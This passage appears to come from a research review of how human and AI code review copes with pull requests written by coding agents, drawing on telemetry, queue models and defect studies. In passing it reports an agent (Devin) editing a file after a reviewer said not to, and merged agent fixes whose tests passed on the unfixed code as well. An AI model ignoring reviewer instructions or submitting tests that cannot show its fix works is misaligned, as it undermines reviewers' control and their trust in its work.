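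Dao and colleagues contrast these merges with long exchanges in which an agent fails to act on feedback. They conclude that agents are reliable on narrow tasks but fragile when a reviewer asks for changes. The claim about reliability is partly circular, because an instant merge is a success by definition. The claim about fragility has limited support. Developers still accepted 68.7% of the pull requests that were not merged instantly. Of the 2,364 pull requests that received human feedback, only 3.8% were abandoned, meaning that a developer rejected them and the agent had made no further changes for more than 14 days after the feedback.

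Some exchanges are long, and they can be frustrating even when the change is merged. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a reviewer who told Devin, "Don't edit this file at all", and had to repeat the request because the next version still contained edits to the file. The project eventually merged the change. In another project, a developer spent about five weeks on a Codex pull request, fixed much of it by hand and closed it unfinished.

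### Predicting review effort from size

Dao and colleagues also tested whether projects could identify the most demanding agent-written pull requests before anyone reviewed them. They measured effort by counting reviews and comments, and defined the top fifth of pull requests as high-effort. Size correlated with effort at about 0.6, so it explained roughly a third of the variation.

They then measured how often each statistical model correctly ranked a pair of pull requests, one high-effort and one not. Guessing would score 50%.

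| Information used | Later pull requests | Repositories not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 93% | 65% |
| Size, file types, description length and other features | 96% | 83% |

Size is a good predictor when the model was trained on the same projects, but a much weaker one elsewhere, so a team would do better to base a line limit on its own history than to copy one from another project. The fuller model could also help a team prioritize its reviews, since the 20% of pull requests it ranks highest include 69% of the high-effort ones.

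However, the models predict how much discussion a change will attract, not how much reading it needs. A reviewer who reads 1,000 lines carefully and approves them without comment adds almost nothing to the effort score. A team that used the models to decide which reviews to skip could also miss a serious defect in a short change that nobody was likely to discuss.

### Comments about code outside the change

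Some problems are visible only to a reviewer who knows the rest of the project. For example, an agent might write a new function when the project already has one that does the same job.

Farrag examined 92,042 comments that people left on specific lines of agent-written pull requests from 2,034 repositories, with the pull requests dating from December 2024 to September 2026. A program extracted names from each comment and looked them up in the project as it stood before the change. In 6.5% of comments, it found the name of a file, function or other item outside the change. One reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function", which referred to an existing function in a file the agent had not touched.

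The program missed many references and flagged some false ones. Its estimated error rates imply that the true share is closer to 9%, but this is a rough figure because the validation sample contained few missed references. Such comments were more common in larger repositories, with the odds rising by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Human-written pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar rise, so this may not be a weakness specific to agents.

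This is evidence that some reviewers look beyond the changed lines, as they must to find many delocalised defects. It doesn't show how many do, because a reviewer who checks another file and finds no conflict has no reason to mention it, and Farrag included only pull requests that had comments on particular lines.

### AI reviewers in open-source projects

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied how review changed as projects adopted AI reviewers, using 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 established GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They compared three periods in each project: before any AI reviewer, after the first language-model reviewers arrived, and after AI agents arrived that could look up other files and run tools.

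Review became faster in two of the three groups of projects. The time from submission to decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in projects that had used few early AI reviewers but adopted agents quickly. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on early AI reviewers.

Dividing decision time by change size makes these results harder to interpret, as it did in the Cisco study. A one-day decision counts as 50 days per thousand lines for a 20-line change, but one day per thousand lines for a 1,000-line change. In the two groups that sped up, reviews involving AI agents tended to cover larger changes, so part of those reviews' apparent advantage may come from dividing by more lines.

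Faster decisions did not come with better review quality. Zhong and colleagues measured quality by six warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a missing description. In the most recent period, at least one warning sign appeared in 71% to 75% of pull requests that only people reviewed and in 78% to 86% of those involving AI agents.

Most of that gap came from one sign, which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that comments on every pull request meets that condition automatically. The study therefore gives little reason to think that AI reviewers made reviews worse, but it also found no improvement, and it did not count missed defects.

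How people responded to the AI reviewer's comments may matter more. When AI agents started the review or several of them took part, they usually posted a summary of the change, and a person replied with one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. People who rely on the summary may never look for problems it omits, a risk that Tufano's experiment also suggested.

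AI comments also seem to influence the code less. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that review comments were followed by related code changes more often when people reviewed human-written code than when an AI agent was involved. Authors may have had good reason to ignore some AI comments, given the false alarms in earlier tests. But if people review less once AI review is introduced, AI comments have to replace some human review as well as add to it. At one company, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68% as AI review spread, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026).

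## Company telemetry: code volume, waiting time and review work

A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour, near the middle of the range Smart Bear recommended after the Cisco study, can review 800 lines a day in two one-hour sessions. At that rate, a 5,000-line pull request would take more than six working days. At 200 lines an hour, it would take twice as long.

Two hours a day is also more than Google's developers spent on review before coding agents existed, when they averaged 3.2 hours a week. At the faster rate of 400 lines an hour, that is enough for 1,280 lines, so a 5,000-line change would take almost four weeks of one developer's review time. If an agent produced 1,000 lines a day, checking them would take a colleague two and a half hours every day.

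Coding agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Nobody could read all of them at the recommended speeds, and many are in projects where nobody would try to review them. The effects are easier to study in companies, because companies usually intend to review their code and their tools automatically log how long reviews take, in records that researchers call telemetry.

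### Why waiting times rise so steeply

The delay includes reading time and any time a pull request waits for the reviewer to finish other work. Pull requests arrive irregularly, so a queue forms even when the reviewer can keep up on average.

In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer takes pull requests in order of arrival, and both the gaps between arrivals and the lengths of reviews vary at random. The average time from submission to the end of the review is then:

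average time in days = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per day − arrivals per day)

The table applies this to a reviewer who can complete an average of ten reviews a day.

| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity used | Average time to finish (days) | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 7 | 70% | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 | 19 |
| 10 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

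When arrivals rise by 35.7%, from seven a day to 9.5, the average time rises sixfold, from a third of a day to two days. The reviewer still reads each change as quickly as before, and almost all of the extra time is waiting. The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting arrival rate. The same 35.7% rise from five arrivals a day would increase the average time by only 56%, from 0.2 days to 0.31.

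The model leaves out most of the ways people respond to a queue. Reviewers can work late, take urgent changes first, ask a colleague to help or read less carefully, and authors can stop submitting changes. But the model does explain how a company can go from keeping up with reviews to being overwhelmed without a dramatic increase in code.

At the software company Assembled, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after engineers adopted coding agents. Wang (2026), the company's chief technology officer, reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that the company was opening more pull requests but merging only slightly more, and that a single engineer might have dozens waiting. He concluded that human review had become the bottleneck. These figures come from the company itself, with no similar company for comparison.

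### Chen and Stratton's study

A much larger study, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), does have a comparison group. It uses data from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track engineering teams. The data link GitHub activity with task lists, calendars and records of AI use. The study's November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), which summarises the results.

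The study compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, which economists call a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one firm adopts a coding agent in March and a similar firm adopts one in September. The second firm's change between March and September indicates how the first would have changed without the agent. The estimated effect is the first firm's change over those months minus the second's.

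The design works only if the firms would have changed in similar ways without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and small trials delay adoption much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. A firm might still buy agents just as it starts a major project, or tighten its review rules at the same time. The estimated effect of the agents would then include the effects of those decisions.

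The estimates are also averages for whole firms, including engineers who rarely use the tools, so the effect on an engineer who uses agents constantly is probably larger. Chen and Stratton, in an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, dated a firm's adoption from the day it began using a business licence.

The table gives the November estimates as Woodruff reports them.

| Measure | Change after firms adopted coding agents |
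|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline statistical significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time waiting for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

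An "issue" here is a task in Jira, a program teams use to plan and track their work. An issue counts as resolved once its code is in use, so resolved issues are a better measure of finished work than lines of code or pull requests. Firms needed about 19% more pull requests per resolved issue than before. The issues do not seem to have become larger. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

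The claim that agents produce more code but no more software comes from that earlier version, which used data from 718 firms up to March 2026. It found no significant increase in resolved issues and ruled out one larger than 12%. The November estimate is higher, at 13.7%. The newer data cover five more months, during which agents improved, and a somewhat different set of firms. Some of the extra code is therefore probably turning into finished work, though most of the gain in code volume still does not.

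### More changes or larger ones

Lines of code grew only a little faster than pull requests. If all the new lines went through pull requests, the average change grew by about 6%. Reviewers at these firms mainly had to handle more changes rather than much larger ones, so limiting the size of each change would have done little to reduce their load.

Reviewers also asked for revisions more often after adoption. In the August version of the paper, they did so for about 25% of pull requests, up from 13% before, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper. The article says this suggests that the main problem is the quality of the drafts, not their number.

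A rough calculation suggests that the number of pull requests matters at least as much as their quality. Suppose each request for revisions leads to one more review. Before adoption, 100 pull requests would need 113 reviews. Afterwards there would be 123 pull requests, based on the increase in the August data, and they would need about 154 reviews. If the rate of revision requests had stayed at 13%, they would have needed 139. So 26 of the 41 extra reviews come from having more pull requests, and 15 from the higher rate of revision requests. A difficult change may go back several times, which would make quality matter more than this estimate suggests, but adding reviewers would still relieve much of the pressure.

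Reviewers may also have asked for more revisions because their standards rose. Chen and Stratton interviewed 21 people, and Woodruff mentions one of them, an engineer whose company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. A rule like that would lengthen reviews even if the code had not changed.

### Waiting time and working time

Extra reading probably accounts for less than half of the 58.5% increase in "active review time". If firms had 35.7% more pull requests and reviewers spent 58.5% more working hours on each one, review labour would have risen by 115%, but Chen and Stratton estimate a rise of 43.4%. The most likely explanation is that active review time counts all elapsed hours between the start of a review and its approval, including hours when the author was making revisions or the reviewer was doing something else.

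Review labour is the better measure of how much attention the code received. It rose by about 6% per pull request but hardly changed per line, because total labour and lines of code both rose by 44%. Reviewers at these firms therefore seem to have spent about as much time on each line as before, on average. A developer who used to spend 3.2 hours a week on review, as Google's did, would now spend about 4.6 hours.

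The three estimates of review time are slightly inconsistent. Approval time should be the sum of waiting time and active time, so it can't grow by a smaller percentage than both. The estimates may cover slightly different sets of pull requests, and differences of a few percentage points between them mean little.

Approval time rose by about 56%, far less than the sixfold rise in the queue example, although the increase in pull requests is the same. The 56% rise matches what the formula gives for a reviewer who started at half capacity. But the firms also shifted labour from coding to review, which shortens queues, so the match doesn't show how busy their reviewers were. The average across 655 firms could also include some where review hardly slowed and others that resemble Assembled.

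### Why firms can't simply add reviewers

Coding labour fell by 22.7%, so firms had some time for review. But that time is useful only if the people who have it can judge the code. Woodruff reports that reviewers were already familiar with the code in 82.8% of reviews.

A company with enough reviewers overall can still have a long queue if too many changes need the same reviewer. Suppose one reviewer knows the payment system, another knows the search system, and each can complete ten reviews a day. If seven changes arrive for each system daily, the average change takes a third of a day to get through review. If the company then starts using agents heavily on payments, so that 9.5 payment changes and 4.5 search changes arrive each day, the total is still 14, against a capacity of 20. But payment changes now take two days on average, while search changes take less than a fifth of a day.

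The search reviewer could help with payments, but she would first need to learn that system. Until then, she would read more slowly or miss more defects, particularly delocalised ones. A new employee has the same problem with every part of the codebase. Agents may make this problem worse over time, because writing code is one of the main ways developers become familiar with it.

Company rules can further reduce the number of available reviewers. Pipeline Mag describes a junior engineer in Chen and Stratton's interviews whose project had a single approver, a senior colleague who looked at the junior's work about once a week. With one review session a week, a change finished at a random time waits three and a half days on average, even when few other changes are waiting.

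### Two simulated futures

Chen and Stratton also built a model of software production and used it to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace while coding gets faster, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year on average, and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year.

Output levels off in the first case because review eventually limits how much software a firm can finish, and faster coding then only lengthens the queue. The second case assumes review becomes fast enough to remove that limit. It estimates the value of this change, but the simulation doesn't establish that firms can achieve it. Both figures also assume that coding keeps improving as modeled, so they are more useful as a comparison than as forecasts.

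Woodruff worries about how managers will react to the gap between the two. A company could speed up review with smaller changes, better tests and tools that make code easier to understand. Or it could let more changes through automatically and set targets for time to merge. Approval times would fall in both cases, and the company's dashboard would not show which it had done.

### From commits to releases

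*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar loss between writing code and finishing software among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It used Microsoft's internal records and public traces of AI use to identify when each developer adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete a task by themselves.

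Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter's activity with that of a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. They chose earlier developers because people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The matched developers had been about equally active over the previous 12 weeks. The researchers also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI to check that the method did not produce effects by itself.

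With all three generations of tools, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes, usually smaller than a pull request), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (numbered versions that users install). With interactive agents alone, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

The first two of those figures imply about five times as many lines per pull request, whereas Chen and Stratton's imply almost no growth. The kind of work may explain much of the difference. Demirer and colleagues mainly studied public repositories, where developers often add code to their own projects without opening a pull request, and their data exclude most companies' internal software. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that a solo developer whose program has no users yet has different problems from a team maintaining a decade-old product. The firms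 Chen and Stratton studied are more like that team, so the figures from their study are the better guide to code review at companies.

The drop from commits to releases is also limited as evidence about review, because it can have other causes. A developer can make many more commits to one project without starting another, and a team that releases monthly can put more into each release. Releases also depend on testing, design decisions and marketing. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly cites data from the testing service CircleCI on 28 million automated runs, which show high activity on the separate branches where developers prepare changes but flat or falling activity on the main branch that receives them. In the same article, an engineering director at Anthropic names code review, verification and security as bottlenecks, and singles out the automated systems that build and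 test code.

People may not use new software even when it is released. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. They found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in the apps' total use during their first three months.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the losses with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. For example, an autonomous agent can produce a whole pull request, but a person still has to review it before the merge. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At higher values, extra AI output can more easily make up for a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate a low elasticity of 0.25.

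If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula:

output = (½ × AI input⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Doubling the AI input gives (½ × ⅛ + ½)^(−1/3), or about 1.21.

| AI input | Human effort | Output | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 | 21% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 | 26% |
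| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 100% |

Doubling AI output without adding human effort already gives a company most of the benefit it could ever get from increasing AI output alone. The gain also shrinks at every stage. If the 21% increase passes into another stage with the same formula, such as preparing a release, the final increase is only about 9%.

The example uses equal weights for simplicity, but the results are sensitive to this choice. If the AI input had a weight of three quarters, doubling it would raise output by 43%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by 59%, a considerably higher ceiling than with equal weights.

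The elasticity could also change. It describes how people and AI tools worked together from 2022 to 2026, when a person normally had to approve each change. If AI reviewers became reliable enough to replace some of that reading, AI output would substitute more easily for human effort and the ceiling would rise. A company could get the same increase in measured output by dropping review, because the model counts releases but not the defects in them. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they could judge software quality only indirectly, from app ratings and downloads.

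### Faros AI's figures

Some of the most widely quoted figures on review overload come from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. In June 2025 it published data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests. Their pull requests were 154% larger, review took 91% longer, and they had 9% more bugs. Company-wide measures of how quickly and reliably software reached users stayed flat.

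These are correlations, and teams that use AI heavily may also work on newer products, where changes are larger and bugs more common with or without AI. Faros AI also has a commercial reason to publicise a problem that its customers would want to measure. The data predate most of the progress in coding agents that Chen and Stratton's figures cover.

Taken at face value, the figures imply that heavy users' reviewers faced about five times as many lines, because there were almost twice as many pull requests and each was two and a half times as long. Review time grew less than size did, so reviewers got through about a third more lines for each hour a review was open. These figures are closer to the popular picture of overwhelmed reviewers than Chen and Stratton's results are. The biggest difference is in the size of changes, which rose by 154% in the telemetry and about 6% in Chen and Stratton's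 study. Chen and Stratton's estimate deserves more weight because it follows the same firms before and after adoption.

### Whether busy reviewers rubber-stamp

At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, review became slower and comments more common, which suggests that overloaded reviewers did not generally stop reading. The day before reading the paper, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by rubber-stamping it. Woodruff withdrew the claim because of these results.

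The results count against rubber-stamping as the typical response, particularly the finding that review labour kept pace with the number of lines. But averages can't rule out a good deal of rubber-stamping. Suppose a team used to spend an hour on each of ten pull requests. Now, out of every ten, it approves five after a minute each and spends three hours and nine minutes on each of the other five. The average has risen by 58%, similar to the increase in active review time, although half of the changes were approved almost unread. To detect this, researchers would need the full distribution of review times, ideally compared with the number of lines in each change.

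The growth in comments is also less reassuring if AI reviewers wrote many of them. By November, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing. Pipeline Mag reports that by March 2026 AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% rise in comments per pull request in the August version includes AI comments, and AI tools wrote none before, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4%. In open-source projects, by contrast, ordinary human comments on agents' work fell.

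Review work and the amount of unreviewed code can also rise together. At the company where the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, output rose from 21.2 pull requests per developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. If those shares applied at the start and end of that period, the number of pull requests reviewed by people rose from about 19 per developer per month to about 30, while the number without any human review rose from about two to 14.

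Jellyfish's customers are also not a random sample of companies. A firm that pays to analyse its engineering work probably has more orderly review than one that doesn't, and its managers would be more likely to notice a growing queue and assign people to it. Small firms with no formal process may respond quite differently. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of the 377 engineers and managers in a survey sponsored by an AI review vendor called review capacity their biggest bottleneck, but teams can respond to a bottleneck either by waiting for review or by taking shortcuts.

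### Bug reports after adoption

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimate was slightly below zero. This is Chen and Stratton's closest measure of whether review still works. The result is encouraging because the firms were producing 44% more code. If that code had been as faulty as before and reviewers had caught the same share of defects, the number of defects that escaped review would also have risen by 44%. If reviewers initially caught 40% of defects, they would have had to catch about 58% to keep that number constant.

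Reviewers may have managed something like that, given how often they sent changes back. The new code may also have contained fewer defects per line, perhaps because agents wrote more tests or because much of the extra code was simple. Or the defects may have escaped but not yet been reported, especially in code merged shortly before the data ended in August 2026.

Agents may also have changed how often people file reports. When an agent can fix a bug in ten minutes, a developer may fix the bug without filing a Jira report, which would lower the count without any improvement in the code. Automated tools that find and report bugs would raise the count. The count also isn't weighted by severity, so a misaligned button counts as much as a bug that stops customers from paying.

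Jellyfish, summarising a preliminary version of the study, wrote that code quality "doesn't seem to be suffering". The company supplied the data and sells analytics to firms adopting AI, but Chen and Stratton say it checked their manuscript only for confidential information. As Woodruff points out, the paper has no data on production incidents, such as outages, lost data and emergency reversals. A stronger test of code quality would count these incidents and trace each to the change that caused it.

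## Bugs and vulnerabilities that pass review

Bug reports per developer stayed roughly flat at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, but that count mixes old faults with new ones and doesn't show which of them a reviewer could have caught. The number of defects that escape review depends on how many the code contained and what share the reviewers found:

escaped defects = defects introduced × (1 − detection rate)

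Suppose a team introduces 20 defects a month and its reviewers find 60% of them, so eight escape. The team then adopts coding agents and produces three times as much code, with the same number of defects per line. Its reviewers are short of time and find only 40% of the 60 defects, so 36 escape. These numbers and the variations in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Defects introduced | Detection rate | Escaped defects |
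|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Three times the code, same detection | 60 | 60% | 24 |
| Same amount of code, weaker detection | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Three times the code, weaker detection | 60 | 40% | 36 |
| As above, but half as many defects per line | 30 | 40% | 18 |

The extra code alone triples the escaped defects, while the drop in detection alone raises them by half. Someone who sees only the last column can't work out the cause, since 24 escaped defects could also come from 40 defects at a detection rate of 40%. Most field studies have this problem because their data include only the defects that people noticed later.

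### Missed defects before coding agents

Reviewers missed many defects when people wrote all the code. *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined code review at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The study used SZZ, an algorithm that traces each bug fix back to the change that probably introduced the bug. By this method, 54% of the reviewed changes had introduced bugs.

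The 54% figure is the share of changes in which reviewers missed at least one bug, not the share of bugs they missed. A change is counted whether reviewers caught nine of its ten bugs or none, and a large change has more chances to contain a bug. Reviewers' workload and experience were both associated with how often bugs got through, though busy reviewers may also receive the hardest changes.

*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) compared components within three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Coverage is the share of changes that were reviewed. Participation reflects how seriously reviewers treated those changes, for example whether anyone discussed them and whether they were approved faster than 200 lines an hour. The researchers estimated that low coverage added up to two defects per component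 after release, and low participation up to five. Requiring an approval for every change guarantees coverage, but it doesn't improve participation if reviewers approve changes without examining them.

Losing Fagan's inspection meetings may matter less than losing careful reading. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Votta in which inspectors found most defects while preparing alone. It also cites an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono that found no significant difference in defect detection between inspections with and without meetings.

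Security flaws are particularly hard to spot because the code usually works when used as intended. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with known vulnerabilities. None of them found every vulnerability. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

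*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examines real reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. It compares 516 reviews that identified a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch the defect when the review took longer, and less likely when the change touched more directories. The directory finding fits the experiments on delocalised defects. The researchers assembled the two groups separately, so 516 out of 890 is not a detection rate.

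### The dispute over Microsoft's 15%

In the 2015 Microsoft paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford argued that reviews often fail to find the functional defects that should block a change. They pointed out that only about 15% of reviewers' comments indicated a possible defect.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the share of review comments about defects does not show what share of the defects reviewers found. Suppose a reviewer leaves 20 comments on a change and three of them, or 15%, are about defects. The reviewer found every defect if the change had three, but only a tenth of them if it had 30. Without the comments about style, the share would have been 100%, but the reviewer would have found no more defects.

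The objection is correct, but the post overstates its case in arguing that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half of them would include a comment about a defect. If each comment independently had a 15% chance of concerning a defect, 48% of reviews would include at least one such comment. That share would be lower still if these comments clustered in a few faulty changes.

In the Microsoft paper, code authors considered only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the codebase before, but 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. Usefulness doesn't directly measure defect detection, but Czerwonka and colleagues later reported that the comments developers valued most included those on functional problems and missing validation checks. Reviewers new to a part of the codebase may therefore catch fewer defects at first.

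### Flaws in code straight from the model

Published flaw rates for AI-written code range from a fraction of a percent to well over half, largely because researchers count at different stages. Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions and a scanner flags 400 of them. Developers and reviewers repair 300 before the merge, so 100 flagged functions enter the codebase. One of those later leads to a published vulnerability. The flaw rate is 40%, 10% or 0.1%, depending on when researchers count. The 40% rate is measured before anyone reviews the code, so it isn't evidence of how well review works.

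Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, measured this earliest stage. Four of Anthropic's Claude models wrote Python code for 26 prompts, each chosen to invite a particular weakness, such as a database query that an attacker can alter. The scanners CodeQL and Bandit then checked the code. In one version of the experiment, the model tried to repair its own code using the scanners' findings and comments from a second AI model.

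| Model | First drafts with no scanner findings | No findings after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 54% | 70% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 75% |
| Sonnet 5 | 35% | 65% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 67% |

Between 46% and 69% of first drafts therefore had at least one finding. The rate for ordinary programming is probably lower, since most tasks don't invite these weaknesses. Sonnet 5 did worse than Sonnet 4.6, so a newer model was not always safer. All four models are older than the Claude 5.5 models that Shen and colleagues tested as reviewers.

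The repair results probably overstate how well the method works, because the models saw findings from the same scanners that later scored their repairs. When the models received only the second AI model's comments and general security guidance, total findings fell by 42% instead of 57%. Between 15% and 22% of repairs also introduced at least one type of finding that the first draft did not have, so approving a fix without rereading the code is risky.

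Surikov also cites the often-quoted figure that 45% of AI-generated code samples fail security tests. It comes from Veracode, which sells code scanning, so it is best treated as tentative until independent researchers have checked it.

It is hard to tell whether such rates are unusually bad without comparing them with rates for human-written code. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) extracted the written descriptions from Python and Java functions in more than 17,000 GitHub projects and had ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder write new functions from them. They compared the models' versions with the originals, more than 500,000 samples in all, using Pylint and PMD to check for general defects and Semgrep to check for vulnerabilities.

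In Python, the models produced on average about 4,000 fewer defective samples than people did, but in Java they produced about 22,000 more. They produced more vulnerable samples in both languages, about 5,000 more in Python and 18,000 more in Java. The models' code was shorter and simpler, so length doesn't explain the extra vulnerabilities.

However, the comparison is uneven because the human functions came from published projects, whose developers may have tested, reviewed and corrected them. The models' versions were first drafts generated without access to the rest of the project. A fair test of which defects reach users would put both through the same review.

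Testing agents on isolated prompts can also miss flaws that they pick up from surrounding code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) investigates whether agents copy insecure patterns from a project's existing code into new code. Reviewers could find such flaws especially hard to notice, because the new code would look consistent with the code around it.

### Flaws in merged code

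Studies of merged code show what projects accepted, but they have to separate new flaws from existing ones. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) does this by comparing scans of each file from just before and just after an AI-authored commit. In one commit by Claude, for example, the scanner ESLint flagged an object that defined the same key twice. In JavaScript the second value silently replaces the first, so a reviewer could easily approve a setting that has no effect.

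*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) notes that 22.7% of the issues introduced by AI-authored commits were still in the latest version of the projects. The others disappeared because somebody fixed them or later changes happened to remove the code. The figure doesn't measure how often reviewers miss issues, since a commit can enter a project without review.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modified agent-written code less often than human-written code. But when developers did modify agent-written code, they fixed mistakes more often than they adapted it to new needs, which was not true of human-written code.

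Surikov cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 AI-attributed files in public GitHub repositories. At least one known type of weakness appeared in 12.1% of the files, and the rates were highest in Python. The difference between this figure and the 46% to 69% Surikov found in raw output can't be attributed to review, because Surikov tested only Python, on tasks chosen because they often lead to weaknesses, and the GitHub study does not establish how many of the files anyone had reviewed.

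*Beyond Bug Fixes* used SonarQube to compare the code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. Some agents introduced many more issues than others, mainly because they changed more code. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers divided the number of issues by the number of lines changed. Most issues concerned maintainability, while bugs were rarer but often severe.

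*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests that developers had accepted or rejected without discussion, and found that 98.53% left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the figure measures net change and many pull requests don't touch code that affects security. In one group, 1.21% of pull requests introduced a certain type of weakness and 1.10% fixed the same type, which would almost cancel out in the total.

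Passing tests that come with an agent's change can give reviewers false confidence in it. A good test for a bug fix fails on the old code and passes on the new code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, found that the tests included with merged fixes usually passed on the unfixed code too. Slow code still gives the right answer, so a test that checks only the answer can't show that the fix made the code faster.

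### Fixes after the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did the most careful follow-up of merged agent-written pull requests. They looked for later pull requests that fixed problems the earlier ones had introduced, and compared agents' pull requests with people's in popular open-source projects during the first half of 2025.

A possible fix had to merge within 30 days, carry a "fix" label in the dataset and change at least one of the same files. Because developers often edit the same file for unrelated reasons, the researchers then checked whether each possible fix corrected the original change. Two researchers labelled a sample of 50 pairs of changes and possible fixes, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. A human annotator later checked 60 cases in which the model had identified a direct fix and agreed with 54.

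| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a confirmed fix | 3.7% | 2.3% |

Within the same repositories, agent-written pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of a confirmed fix (margin of error 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

These rates are minimums. The search missed fixes that took longer than 30 days, formed part of a larger change or touched only other files. The last group may include many delocalised defects, because a developer can sometimes repair these in either of the places involved.

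The gap between agents and people also has several possible explanations. If reviewers normally find 60% of defects, agents' changes could contain about 60% more defects, or reviewers could be catching only 36% of the defects in them. The comparison did not adjust for the size of the change or the type of task. The same agent also made 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' work. Developers who can get a fix from an agent in minutes may repair small faults they would otherwise have left alone, which would add to the count.

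Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no such disadvantage when they applied SZZ to their equal samples of merged agent-written and human-written pull requests. In each of the four periods they studied, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests had introduced a bug, although the difference was statistically significant in only one period and negligible in size.

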